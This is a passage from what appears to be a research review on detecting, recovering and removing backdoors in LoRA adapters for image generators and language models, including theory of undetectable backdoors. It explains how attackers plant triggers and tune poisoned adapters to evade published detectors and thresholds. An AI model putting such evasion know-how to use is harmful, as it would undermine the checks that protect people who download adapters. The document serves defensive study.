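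Other detectors measure different things:

- UFID, from Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, generates several variations of a prompt's picture and compares them. If they are too similar, the prompt is suspicious. It needs no access to the model's internals.
- NaviT2I measures how much each token changes the activity of the network's neurons in the first few denoising steps. A trigger token tends to change it more than ordinary words do.
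- *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) follows how attention changes from step to step, where T2IShield averages over the steps.
- *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) deliberately scales the cross-attention and observes the response. It requires access to the model's internals and a small set of clean prompts.
- *BlackMirror* (2026) looks for mismatches between what the prompt asks for and what the picture contains.
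- *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) checks whether the model's noise estimates are consistent from one step to the next.

### Learning what normal generation looks like

Li and colleagues' detector, NDDL, learns only from clean prompts. At each denoising step, it computes 12 kinds of measurement, four each on the attention maps, the latent and the estimated noise. These include how widely attention is spread over the words and how much the latent changed since the previous step. A small network learns to predict how the measurements will change by the next step.

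For a new prompt, NDDL compares the prediction with what the model actually does. If r is the list of d measurements, the error at step t is

E = (1/d) ‖r(t+1) − r̂(t+1)‖²

where r̂ is the prediction. NDDL averages the error over windows of five steps and takes the highest window as the prompt's score, so that a brief disturbance doesn't get lost in the average of the whole run. The threshold is the mean score of some held-out clean prompts plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

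Li and colleagues tested NDDL and four other detectors on MasqLoRA, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts. The table shows their accuracy. STEDF, a detector from *STEDiff* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), combines a pattern in the weights with the model's behaviour across denoising steps.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| UFID | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| T2IShield | 81.3% | 86.8% |
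| NaviT2I | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| STEDF | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| NDDL | 98.2% | 98.1% |

UFID does poorly because the pictures MasqLoRA produces aren't unusually similar to each other. MasqLoRA replaces the car with a cat, but the cats can differ as much as the cars would have.

The AUCs for these tests are all within one percentage point of the accuracies. A detector that gives graded scores and has an accuracy of 68% would normally have an AUC of about 0.75. Calculating the AUCs from yes-or-no verdicts would explain the close match, but AUCs calculated that way would add nothing to the accuracies.

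NDDL works best when it combines its measurements. On BadT2I, the attention measurements alone gave 63.5% accuracy, the latent alone 59.5% and the noise alone 58.7%, while all three together gave 99.0%. The middle steps (16 to 30 of 50) were the most useful and the first 15 the least. NaviT2I uses early steps, so which steps are most useful depends on what the detector measures. NDDL was less accurate on models that use a transformer as the denoiser, with 91.2% for Stable Diffusion v3.5 and 92.3% for PixArt-α, and neither of those tests used MasqLoRA.

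As with screening adapters, false alarms would outnumber correct ones. If one prompt in a thousand is triggered and NDDL has the same error rate on clean and triggered prompts, it would raise about 18 false alarms for each correct one.

### Would these detectors flag an activation word?

The bigger doubt is about the clean prompts. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both took theirs from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users. Few of those prompts are likely to contain the activation word of the adapter being tested. The results therefore show that the detectors can tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones, but not whether they can tell a trigger from an activation word.

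UFID, NaviT2I and BlackMirror are likely to have trouble telling harmless adapters from backdoored ones. An adapter for a cartoon character is supposed to produce the same figure whenever its activation word appears, and UFID treats that kind of similarity between pictures as a sign of a backdoor. The word is also supposed to have a much larger effect than its neighbours, which is the signal NaviT2I uses. BlackMirror relies on the prompt's meaning, but a made-up activation word has no meaning outside the adapter. The word itself may not distinguish the two kinds of adapter either, since "Mignneko", one of VillanDiffusion's triggers, could easily be a character's name.

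Li and colleagues do not report the simple experiment of loading a few dozen clean character and style adapters, running each on prompts with and without its activation word, and counting the false alarms.

NDDL might work better here than the others, because it learns what is normal by running the suspect model on clean prompts. A screener could include the advertised activation word in those prompts, so that only other words would stand out. With MasqLoRA, "car" would then count as normal, while "cool car" might still be flagged. The screener can't do this if the uploader never mentions the activation word.

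Activation words also cause problems for defences that alter the prompt, because misspelling one would probably switch off the feature the user downloaded the adapter for. Such changes can stop a backdoor from working. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), a backdoor made the model draw a chow chow (a breed of dog) for "beautiful car", but the misspelling "beautful car" produced a car. Small changes of this kind reduced attack success from 100% to zero in many of the tests. PEPPER also relies on changing the prompt.

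### Recovering the trigger

Once a detector has flagged a prompt, Wang and colleagues look for the trigger by splitting the prompt in half, generating a picture from each half, and keeping the half whose picture resembles the original picture. They repeat this until only the trigger is left. Reducing a 16-token prompt to one token takes four splits and at most eight new pictures. If neither half reproduces the original picture, they treat the flag as a false alarm. However, a split can fall in the middle of a trigger like "cool car", so that neither half contains the whole trigger. The F1 score was 86.4%.

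NDDL tests each word in a prompt by replacing it with several filler words, such as "the" or "of", one at a time. If the anomaly score drops sharply for most of the fillers, the word is probably part of the trigger. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, NDDL identified every trigger token in 98.5% of MasqLoRA prompts, and in 89.2% of prompts where the trigger was a whole sentence.

Someone auditing a new adapter has no triggered prompt to start from. Trigger inversion exists for diffusion models too, but the best-known methods look for a pattern that the attacker adds to the random noise from which generation starts, rather than a trigger in the prompt.

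*Elijah* (2023) was the first of these. In a backdoored model, the trigger pattern shifts the noisy image, and that shift must survive from step to step for the attack to work. Elijah searches for a pattern with this property, generates pictures from it, and checks how similar the pictures are to each other and how smooth they are from pixel to pixel. *TERD* (2024) starts from a random guess at the pattern and improves it using steps close to pure noise. It then generates a picture from the improved guess and uses steps at both ends of the process to refine the guess further. TERD checks the recovered pattern instead of the pictures. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) covers repairing the model as well as identifying the backdoor.

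*A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a newer method, PureDiffusion. The paper reports that Elijah struggles with difficult trigger patterns and that TERD does poorly on some combinations of trigger and target. It also notes that an attacker could evade TERD with a trigger that resembles ordinary noise. In the paper's results, PureDiffusion recovers and detects triggers that both older methods miss.

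These methods don't help much with shared adapters because the user's own software generates the starting noise, and someone who only uploads an adapter can't add a pattern to it. Wang and colleagues note that attacks with text triggers don't change the noise. Finding a text trigger means searching over words, which is as difficult as it is for language models, and each candidate takes longer to test. A list of 10,000 words gives 100 million two-word phrases, and trying them all at one second per picture would take more than three years.

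Lyu and colleagues suggest a cheaper search, which they call systematic semantic probing. They assume that attackers prefer common words, and that the trigger will be close to whatever the adapter is about. For a car adapter, the screener would do the following:

1. Measure how similar "car" and "cool car" are in the base model.
2. Measure the same similarity with the adapter loaded.
3. Repeat for other common adjectives, and look for a phrase whose similarity has dropped sharply.

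In the paper's example, the backdoored adapter's similarity to the base model dropped sharply for the word "cool" in both the text encoder and the U-Net, while a clean adapter stayed close to the base model. The text-encoder comparison requires no images, so a screener could test thousands of phrases quickly.

The only evidence so far is one illustration, with no error rates. It is also a favourable case, because MasqLoRA moves the trigger's embedding towards another concept, and the probe measures that shift. VillanDiffusion doesn't change the text encoder, so the embeddings would stay the same and the screener would have to examine the U-Net. The probe might also flag a clean adapter that gives an ordinary phrase a special meaning. Still, of the methods covered here, the probe is the closest to what an auditor of image adapters needs, and testing it on a few hundred clean adapters wouldn't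 be expensive.

### Judging the adapter file alone

No published study appears to have tested a weight-only backdoor detector on adapters for image generators. PEFTGuard's test on images used a classifier rather than a generator. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested WSD on three language model families and list other architectures as future work.

STEDF comes closest to detecting backdoors from weights alone, because part of its signal is in the weights. Pan and colleagues observed that when a backdoor is trained, changes build up abnormally in certain places, and they report a detection rate of up to 99.8%. But STEDF also uses the model's behaviour across denoising steps, so it has to run the model. In Li and colleagues' test, STEDF scored 97.5% on MasqLoRA, but this is a rate for sorting prompts and doesn't measure how often STEDF would wrongly reject a clean adapter.

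There is good evidence that the weights of image adapters reveal something about their content. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) trained networks on thousands of adapters, some for image generators and some for language models. The tasks included predicting from the weights alone whether the person an adapter depicts has facial hair, and how well the adapter's pictures match their prompts. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) joins all of an adapter's LoRA matrices into one long list of numbers, and models the lists for many different people as points in a simpler space. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) also uses weights to describe adapters, including ones that weren't in its database.

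A backdoor detector might be able to identify a hidden second subject from an adapter's weights in the same way as the advertised one. But if even a beard leaves a trace, ordinary differences in content must change the weights in many ways, and the detector has to distinguish all of those changes from a backdoor.

### What would have to be rebuilt

As with language models, a weight-only detector would need separate reference adapters for each base model. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion v1.5 receives each text token as 768 numbers and the one in SDXL receives 2,048, so even matrices with the same role have different shapes. Models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net to denoise have different layers altogether.

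The detector would also have to handle more kinds of module. WSD reads four attention projections in one layer, whereas an image adapter may change any combination of the text encoder, the U-Net's cross-attention, and the U-Net's other layers. MasqLoRA depends heavily on the text encoder, so a detector that read only the U-Net would miss much of the attacker's changes.

Some adapters modify convolutions, whose weights form a four-dimensional block. Singular values exist only for a matrix, so the weights must first be rearranged into one, a step that isn't needed with language models. With 320 input channels, 320 output channels and a 3-by-3 filter, the 921,600 weights could form a 320-by-2,880 matrix or a 960-by-960 one. The two matrices have the same Frobenius norm but different singular values. A typical rank-8 update has at most 8 non-zero singular values in the first layout and up to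 24 in the second. The choice may not matter much, as long as the reference adapters and the suspect adapter use the same layout.

Variation in training recipes is probably the hardest part. Lyu and colleagues used ranks of 8 for the text encoder and 16 for the U-Net on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with a U-Net learning rate of 0.0004. *LoRango* (2026), another study of attacks on image adapters, trained its clean adapters at rank 4 with a main learning rate of 0.00005, one eighth as high. Hobbyists' settings surely vary even more. Differences in norm as small as those Lelle measured would disappear among adapters trained so differently.

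The adapters from existing attack studies wouldn't make a fair reference set either. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, Lyu and colleagues list 28 million parameters for the MasqLoRA adapter and 11 million for the clean one. A classifier trained on files like these could get a perfect score from file size alone.

A better collection would consist of matched pairs of adapters, one with a hidden trigger and one without. In one respect this is easier than for language models, because clean adapters with activation words already serve as the control that has a harmless rule. The collection should also include clean adapters with several activation words, such as one for each of a character's outfits. A backdoored adapter has the same structure and may differ only in that the uploader left one word out of the description.

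A screener could therefore look for likely trigger words instead of classifying the adapter as a whole. In cross-attention, the key and value matrices act directly on the text embeddings. The screener could multiply the adapter's update to these matrices by the embedding of each word or short phrase, see which produce the strongest response, and compare those with the activation words listed on the adapter's page. This would resemble Khilar's method for fully fine-tuned language models, and it wouldn't require generating any images. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, the screener would need to compare the embeddings before and after that change too. Nobody seems to have tried this on image adapters, and training could easily shift the response to many common words.

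### Adapters that are harmless until combined

People often load several image adapters at once, such as one for a character and another for a style. *LoRango* describes pairs of adapters that exploit this. Each works as advertised on its own, but loading both changes the picture to something the attacker chose, even if the prompt contains no trigger.

Matched pairs of adapters produced the attacker's result 97.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL, while individual adapters did so in 2.8% to 4.6% of pictures. In a test with four pairs, mismatched adapters produced the attacker's result 0.5% of the time. The attack still worked in 87% to 99% of cases when four unrelated adapters were also loaded.

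Probing each adapter separately would almost certainly miss a backdoor split across two adapters, whatever words the screener tried. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 adapters form 499,500 pairs. The attack is less likely to reach any given person, though, because the same user has to download both files. The evidence that each adapter looks harmless alone comes from the images it generates. The extra weights are still in the file, and the modified adapters have about 9% to 10% more parameters than the clean ones, so a weight-only detector might be able to flag one half of a pair where probing can't.

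## How detectors fare against attackers who know about them

Almost all the detection rates so far come from backdoored adapters whose makers weren't trying to avoid detection. An attacker can download a published detector, run it on a finished adapter, and release the adapter only if it passes. The backdoored adapters that reach a screener are then mainly ones that the detector misses.

This matters even if the attacker changes nothing about how they train. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the backdoored adapters that a particular recipe produces. An attacker who makes 20 of them can expect two to pass, and will upload one of those. Ordinary variation between training runs can be enough to make the difference. Of the five poisoned adapters that Lelle's gap statistic missed when the battery had no RFC citations, four came from the same random seed. (Those backdoors were also weak, so they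 wouldn't have been much use to an attacker.)

### What the attacker knows

An adaptive attacker knows which detector is in use and shapes the adapter to pass it. How well this works depends on how much the attacker knows.

An attacker who knows only that a site screens its uploads has to guess what the screening looks for and can't check an adapter in advance. If they know the method, they know which weights it uses and what it measures, and if the threshold is also public, they can calculate the verdict before uploading. Lelle publishes the threshold for the norm statistic, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues publish WSD's thresholds for all three base models.

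PEFTGuard uses a trained classifier, so an attacker can't predict its output from knowing the method alone. But the attacker can train a copy on PADBench, which provides thousands of labelled adapters. The copy only has to be similar enough that an adapter altered to pass it often passes the original too.

If a site tells uploaders whether their adapter passed, an attacker can test against the real detector without building a copy.

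### PEFTGuard against altered adapters

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against attackers at both ends of this range. They altered the weights of backdoored Llama-2-7B adapters for film reviews and measured how many PEFTGuard then classified as clean. They also measured clean accuracy and attack success after the change, since an adapter that evades detection is useless to the attacker if it no longer works.

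Some of the changes were random noise, which needs no knowledge of the detector. The others were optimised against a copy of PEFTGuard with the same training data and settings as the original. The table shows selected results, and its last column is the standard deviation of attack success in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Passed as clean | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Spread |
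|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 0.7 |
| Noise, mildest | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 0.7 |
| Noise, most damaging | 0% | 64.6% | 79.3% | 37.9 |
| Optimised | 16% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 7.1 |
| Optimised | 34% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 16.0 |
| Optimised | 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% | 35.4 |
| Optimised | 86.8% | 97.0% | 57.0% | 35.7 |
| Optimised | 92% | 44.9% | 13.9% | 9.9 |
| Optimised | 100% | 83.4% | 40.8% | 33.1 |
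| Optimised | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% | 48.1 |

Adding noise to backdoored adapters didn't help them evade PEFTGuard, which flagged every one in all six noise settings, including those where the adapter had become bad at its advertised task. This is a fairly weak test, because the noise wasn't designed to evade the detector. The test also covered only backdoored adapters, so a classifier that flagged anything unfamiliar would have done just as well. Adding the same noise to clean adapters would show whether PEFTGuard can still tell the two groups apart.

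Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the optimised changes often worked, but argue that such changes significantly degrade the model and so come at "a considerable cost to the adversary". They say that both clean accuracy and attack success fell notably in the strongest attacks.

Their own table only partly supports this claim. The claim fits the setting where 92% passed, because those adapters were no longer useful for anything. But in eight of the 13 optimised settings, clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original 97.1%. These include the settings where 65% and 86.8% passed, and one of the two where every adapter passed. Clean accuracy is what a downloader would notice, so in these eight settings the altered adapter would look as good as before.

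Attack success fell as more adapters evaded detection, to 79% when 65% of the adapters passed the detector and to 57% when 86.8% passed. How much this matters depends on the use. If a backdoored injection filter lets 57% of triggered attacks through, an attacker who is blocked once can reword the prompt and try again.

### What the averages hide

An average attack success of 45.5% could mean that every adapter's backdoor works about half the time, or that nearly half of the adapters have a backdoor that always works and the rest have none. The second case is much better for an attacker, who can test each adapter and throw away the failures.

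The attack success rates average 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 48.1 points. With that average, the standard deviation can be at most about 50 points, which happens only if every value is 0% or 100%. If the spread is across adapters, which seems likely but isn't stated, nearly all the adapters must be close to one extreme or the other. At least 40% of them must then have kept a backdoor that works on more than half of triggered inputs. PEFTGuard flagged none of the adapters in this setting, so it missed all of these backdoors, and the attack caused almost no loss of clean accuracy.

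The same reasoning applies to the setting where 65% passed. There, an average of 79.1% and a spread of 35.4 points mean that at least 70% of the altered adapters kept a backdoor that works more than half the time. Even if all the others (at most 30%) passed, at least 35% of the adapters both passed and had a working backdoor. An attacker who first discarded the adapters with broken backdoors would have about an even chance or better of getting each remaining one past the detector.

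These are lower bounds calculated from rounded figures. The pass rate in that setting also has a spread of 13 points, presumably because Sun and colleagues trained the classifier several times. But the true share of altered adapters that both pass and work would have to be far smaller to protect anyone. If it were only one in 20, an attacker who tried 60 altered adapters would still have about a 95% chance of getting at least one that did both, assuming the attempts were independent.

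A more useful robustness test would count the adapters that pass the detector, keep their clean accuracy and still have a working backdoor. Sun and colleagues report results for each condition separately, so a reader can only put bounds on how many adapters meet all three.

The test favors the attacker by assuming access to exactly the defender's training data and settings, which few attackers would have. Even with that advantage, the lightest changes got only 14% to 34% of adapters past PEFTGuard. But the test changed only finished adapters, which favors PEFTGuard, because an attacker who controls training has more freedom and might give up less to evade detection. The test also covers only one task and one base model.

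### Detectors without adaptive tests

Unlike PEFTGuard, three other detectors have no reported results against attackers who try to evade them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who isn't adapting to WSD, and call robustness against one who is "an open problem". Pitzalis and colleagues say they didn't evaluate an attacker who tailors an adapter to Z-PEFT, and leave this to future work. Lelle also assumes a fixed attack and treats more sophisticated attackers as out of scope.

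Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a trade-off between how well a backdoor works and how well it is hidden in the weights, but they don't test this. The trade-off is plausible for some backdoors, but it isn't safe to assume it for all of them. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Lelle's adapters with reliable backdoors had the same average norm statistic as clean ones, even though nobody had tried to hide them, so matching clean adapters on that measure didn't require making the backdoors less reliable.

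This concern predates these detectors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues (2022) and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) as evidence that defences based on a network's parameters can be brittle and that attackers can make backdoors harder to see in the weights. Researchers have also published adapter attacks designed to be stealthy, including at NDSS, a major security conference.

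### Keeping the detector secret

One defense is to publish the method but keep the threshold secret. This only hinders attackers whose adapters score between typical clean adapters and typical backdoored ones. The threshold has to sit above the scores of nearly all clean adapters to keep false alarms manageable, so an attacker who lowers an adapter's score to that of a typical clean adapter will pass without knowing the threshold.

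WSD's thresholds are hard to keep secret, because anyone who reproduces the calibration can roughly estimate them. When the clean and poisoned validation scores don't overlap, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned one.

Keeping the trained classifier and its training adapters private probably helps more. In PEFTGuard's test, the attacker's copy had the same training data as the original, and light changes still mostly failed to evade detection. A copy trained on different adapters would presumably help the attacker less, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A site that relied on secrecy would also have to limit how often one person can upload an adapter and see the result, and outside researchers would find it harder to check the site's error rates.

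### Using several unlike detectors

Passing both a weight test and a probing test is harder for an attacker than passing either alone. The best evidence on such a pair comes from Lelle's rule, which flags an adapter if either the norm statistic or the probe battery flags it.

However, the norm statistic caught all 30 poisoned adapters by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that adding probing improves on it. It caught some of them only narrowly, and one of the six adapters that probing missed cleared the norm threshold by less than 1%. The two scores also have a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 34 adapters (1 would mean identical rankings). Some correlation is unavoidable if both respond to poisoning, but it means the two tests are not independent.

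The combined rule for the pair would also wrongly flag at least one of the four clean adapters if the battery left out RFC citations. Lelle sets the probing threshold at 0.025 using the battery that includes them, but without them one clean adapter has a gap of 0.028.

An attacker who knows what a battery contains can choose a trigger unlike anything in it, so the "admin token" trigger, which defeated the gap statistic, would have made a better test. When the battery contained no phrases resembling the trigger, the gap was between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three backdoored adapters and 0.029 for a clean one. The mean attack rate did slightly better, clearly flagging two of the three. Lelle reports only probing results for these adapters, so it isn't known whether the norm statistic would have caught what the battery missed.

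Attackers would find it harder to prepare for a search that generates its own phrases than for a fixed list. Lelle tried a simple version, which started from 64 random prefixes and improved them over four rounds. It ranked all three poisoned adapters as more suspicious than all three clean ones, which would happen by chance one time in 20. STRIP, an older method, mixes other text into an input and measures how uncertain the model becomes. In the same small test, it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. Adding a detector that hasn't been checked on the task and base model in question can therefore make a set of detectors worse.

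### Retraining on evasive examples

A defender can also make altered adapters like those that evaded the detector, label them as backdoored, and train the detector on them. Sun et al. don't report doing this in their robustness tests, and neither Puertolas Merenciano et al. nor Pitzalis et al. had evasive adapters to train on.

Indirect evidence suggests that training a detector on known evasion methods would help it catch them. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT both ranked clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones when their training sets contained no AdaLoRA adapters, but ranked them almost perfectly when the training sets included some. A detector can therefore fail completely on an unfamiliar kind of adapter and still learn to classify it easily from examples.

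The defender would also need to alter clean adapters in the same way and add them to the training data. Otherwise the classifier could learn to recognise the alteration instead of the backdoor, and a new alteration would defeat it. The attacker can also respond by training a copy of the new detector. Each round of retraining makes the attacker do more work, but it covers only methods that somebody has tried, so it can't guarantee detection.

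### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

The last reply is to skip detection and try to remove any backdoor that might be in every downloaded adapter. Sun and colleagues tested three treatments on a Llama-2-7B adapter for film reviews, whose trigger was the fixed sentence about a 3D movie. They assumed the defender had 2,500 clean reviews of each class.

| Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
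|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Further training on clean reviews | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 0% | 64.6% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-mixing combines the fine-tuned weights with those of the original model and then trains on clean data. It did best, removing most of the backdoor at a cost of less than one point of accuracy. (The paper's discussion gives its accuracy as 93.92%, but that is the table's figure for further training, and the introduction agrees with the table.)

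A model with no backdoor makes the mistake the attacker wants 4.6% of the time, so the target for attack success is 4.6%, not zero. Fine-mixing leaves it about 2.6 points above that. DPO's 0% is below the natural error rate, which suggests that it didn't simply remove the backdoor. The attacker wanted the answer "positive", and a model that had become less likely to give that answer would have both very low attack success and poor accuracy on positive reviews.

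Adding random noise to an adapter is not a good way to remove a backdoor, because it tends to damage the advertised task first. In one noise setting in the PEFTGuard test, clean accuracy fell from 97% to 79% while attack success stayed at 96%.

Limiting an adapter's rank might weaken some backdoors. Lelle's attack was less reliable at rank 8 than at rank 16, while clean accuracy hardly changed. But an attacker could use more poisoned examples to compensate, and Lelle didn't measure how many that would take.

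The treatments that worked best need clean data for the adapter's task, which is a practical drawback. Someone with 5,000 labelled reviews could probably train their own adapter and not need the suspect one. A hosting site would need such data for every task its adapters cover, and it isn't obvious what clean data would be for a general chat adapter.

The evidence also comes from a single backdoor that was not designed to survive treatment, and others have proved much more persistent. Lelle cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which triggered behaviour survived standard safety training of the whole model. Luong and Chen also tried to remove backdoors from base models with LoRA training, and usually failed. Backdoors in a base model may be harder to remove than those in an adapter, but these results are a reason not to rely on the 7.2% figure for an adapter from a stranger.

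## What theory says about undetectable backdoors

A defender who retrains a detector after each new evasion doesn't know whether the evasions will ever end. Cryptographers have asked what the best possible attacker could do against all detectors at once, including those not yet built. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectability precisely and proves that some backdoors achieve it. Its theorems are about classifiers, and it isn't immediately clear whether they apply to LoRA adapters.

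### A definition of undetectable

The definition compares an honest training procedure with an attacker's procedure, which returns a model and a secret key. The key lets the attacker make a small change to an input that flips the model's answer. A tester gets a model from one of the two procedures and has to say which. The tester's advantage is

|P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags a clean model)|

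or the gap between recall and false-positive rate. Lelle's probing test without RFC citations had 83% recall and no false alarms, so its measured advantage was 0.83.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. An efficient tester's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a size parameter n, such as the length of a cryptographic key. A negligible advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and the inverse of every other polynomial as n grows. If the advantage is at most one in a million, a detector that flags 1% of clean models flags at most 1.0001% of backdoored ones, and its AUC is at most 0.500001.

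Undetectability is defined relative to a particular honest procedure, so a backdoored model that is hard to distinguish from one kind of clean model might be easy to distinguish from another. The definition also describes only what happens as n grows, so it gives no guarantee for a model of fixed size.

There are two main versions of undetectability. In the query-only (black-box) version, the tester can run the model but can't look inside. In the visible-weights (white-box) version, the tester has access to the whole model, including its weights. The white-box version applies to someone who has downloaded an adapter.

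### When the tester can only run the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect using only queries to the model. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions.

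They also prove a stronger result about the same backdoor, that even someone with the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But they acknowledge that the weights may reveal that a backdoor exists, because nothing hides the cryptographic machinery the attacker adds to the model.

This theorem limits probing much more than it limits reading the weights. Testing many phrases or searching for the trigger would fail against such a backdoor unless the method broke the cryptography. The language-model backdoors in the probing experiments lacked this protection, since inputs close to the trigger often set them off.

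The theorem doesn't directly apply to adapters, because the attacker in the proof enlarges the network. A LoRA adapter can only make low-rank changes to existing matrices, and the proof doesn't show that these changes could implement what the attacker adds.

### When the tester sees the weights

The visible-weights results cover two much narrower kinds of model. Both are classifiers with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained.

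In the first kind, known as random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes the cosine of a random combination of the inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient tester, even one with all the weights and the training data, can distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers, an assumption that much post-quantum encryption also relies on. The second kind uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Its guarantee assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which is the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

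In both cases the attacker uses clean data and unmodified training code and tampers only with the random numbers, so auditing the data would not reveal the backdoor.

The key may give the attacker little advantage, though. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that someone without the key to the random Fourier construction can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well as the attacker's.

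Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectability to deep networks with a random, frozen first layer that compresses the input. Their result holds even against testers with unlimited computing power, but it only limits the testers' advantage to roughly √(m/n) for a layer that turns n numbers into m. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, reducing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of 0.1, which is small but not negligible. The key lets the attacker change any input substantially while barely changing the output. This could hide a change that should affect the output, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the model's answer.

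In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) come closer to practice with a proof for pre-trained image classifiers. Nobody has a formula for how clean trained weights are distributed, so they define clean models as copies of the original classifier with random noise added to some weights. Distinguishing their backdoored models from these copies is at least as hard as sparse PCA. They argue that a sound detector has to accept the noisy copies because the copies give the same answers as the original. This definition is reasonable, but a hosting site could still reject any model with unexplained noise, since few honest uploaders would add it.

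Their experiments also do not clearly match the proof. The backdoored classifiers were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the clean baseline. If the noisy clean copies really give exactly the same outputs as the original, anyone with a labelled test set could detect a loss of eight points, and the guarantee would not apply to the models with the largest losses.

A 2024 extension by Kalavasis and colleagues does cover language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, it relies on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow to use, and even its clean models must contain scrambled circuits. The clean adapters a screener checks would never contain such circuits.

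### Whether the theorems reach LoRA adapters

None of these results covers a LoRA adapter trained by ordinary gradient descent, for several reasons.

The proofs need an exact description of the clean models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues draw their clean hidden weights independently from a normal distribution, but the entries of an adapter's matrices B and A follow no known distribution after a few hundred training steps on a user's data. The variety of clean adapters on a public site probably helps attackers in practice, but it makes undetectability harder to prove.

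Training is another obstacle for an attacker who tampers with the random numbers that initialize LoRA's A matrix, because gradient descent then changes the matrix. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether an undetectable backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive gradient descent.

Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem wouldn't apply even if someone froze A and trained only B. At rank 16 on Llama-2-7B, A would compress 4,096 numbers to 16, much like their first layer, and √(16/4,096) is about 0.06. But the base matrix W also passes the full input forward, so two inputs that A maps to the same 16 numbers would generally produce different outputs. The theorem also requires whole-number inputs, while an adapter inside a transformer receives activations.

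Low rank is also an obstacle to Choudhary and colleagues' approach. Independent noise spread across a whole matrix has full rank, so a rank-16 adapter can't represent it. A version for adapters would need low-rank noise and a new proof that this noise hides the backdoor.

To close the gap, someone would have to fix a base model and an honest recipe, including the data, rank, learning rate and random starting weights. They would then need an attacker's recipe, with a proof that no efficient tester could distinguish its B and A from the honest ones and that the trigger still reliably produces the attacker's output. The tester would know W and so would see ΔW exactly, which means the attacker couldn't use the base weights to conceal the change. That wouldn't rule out a proof, since the tester in the random Fourier theorem also sees everything.

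There is no theorem in the other direction either. The lack of an impossibility proof for adapters isn't evidence that a reliable detector exists.

### Judging an input instead of a file

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, because the 2022 results show that judging a whole model can be impossible. Their defender receives a model together with one input and has to say whether that input sets off a backdoor. The game has four steps:

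1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from that distribution gives the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and says which.

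Defence is possible because the trigger x* is random. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, they could choose an f with an exception at x* and an f* with its exception somewhere else. The pair (f*, x*) would then look like a normal function with a normal input.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − Cεd or one half, whichever is larger, where C is a constant and d is the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels.

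The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect model's answers and uses it to predict the answer on the given input. A small sample is unlikely to include an input that the backdoor affects. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority answer, and rejects the input if that answer differs from the suspect model's.

With the constants in the proof sketch, the chance of failure is at most about 15 × ε × the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, that is 1.5%. A rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B's query and value matrices has 8.4 million trained parameters. If its VC dimension were about that large, which is only a guess, keeping the limit at 1.5% would require a backdoor that affected at most one input in 8.4 billion.

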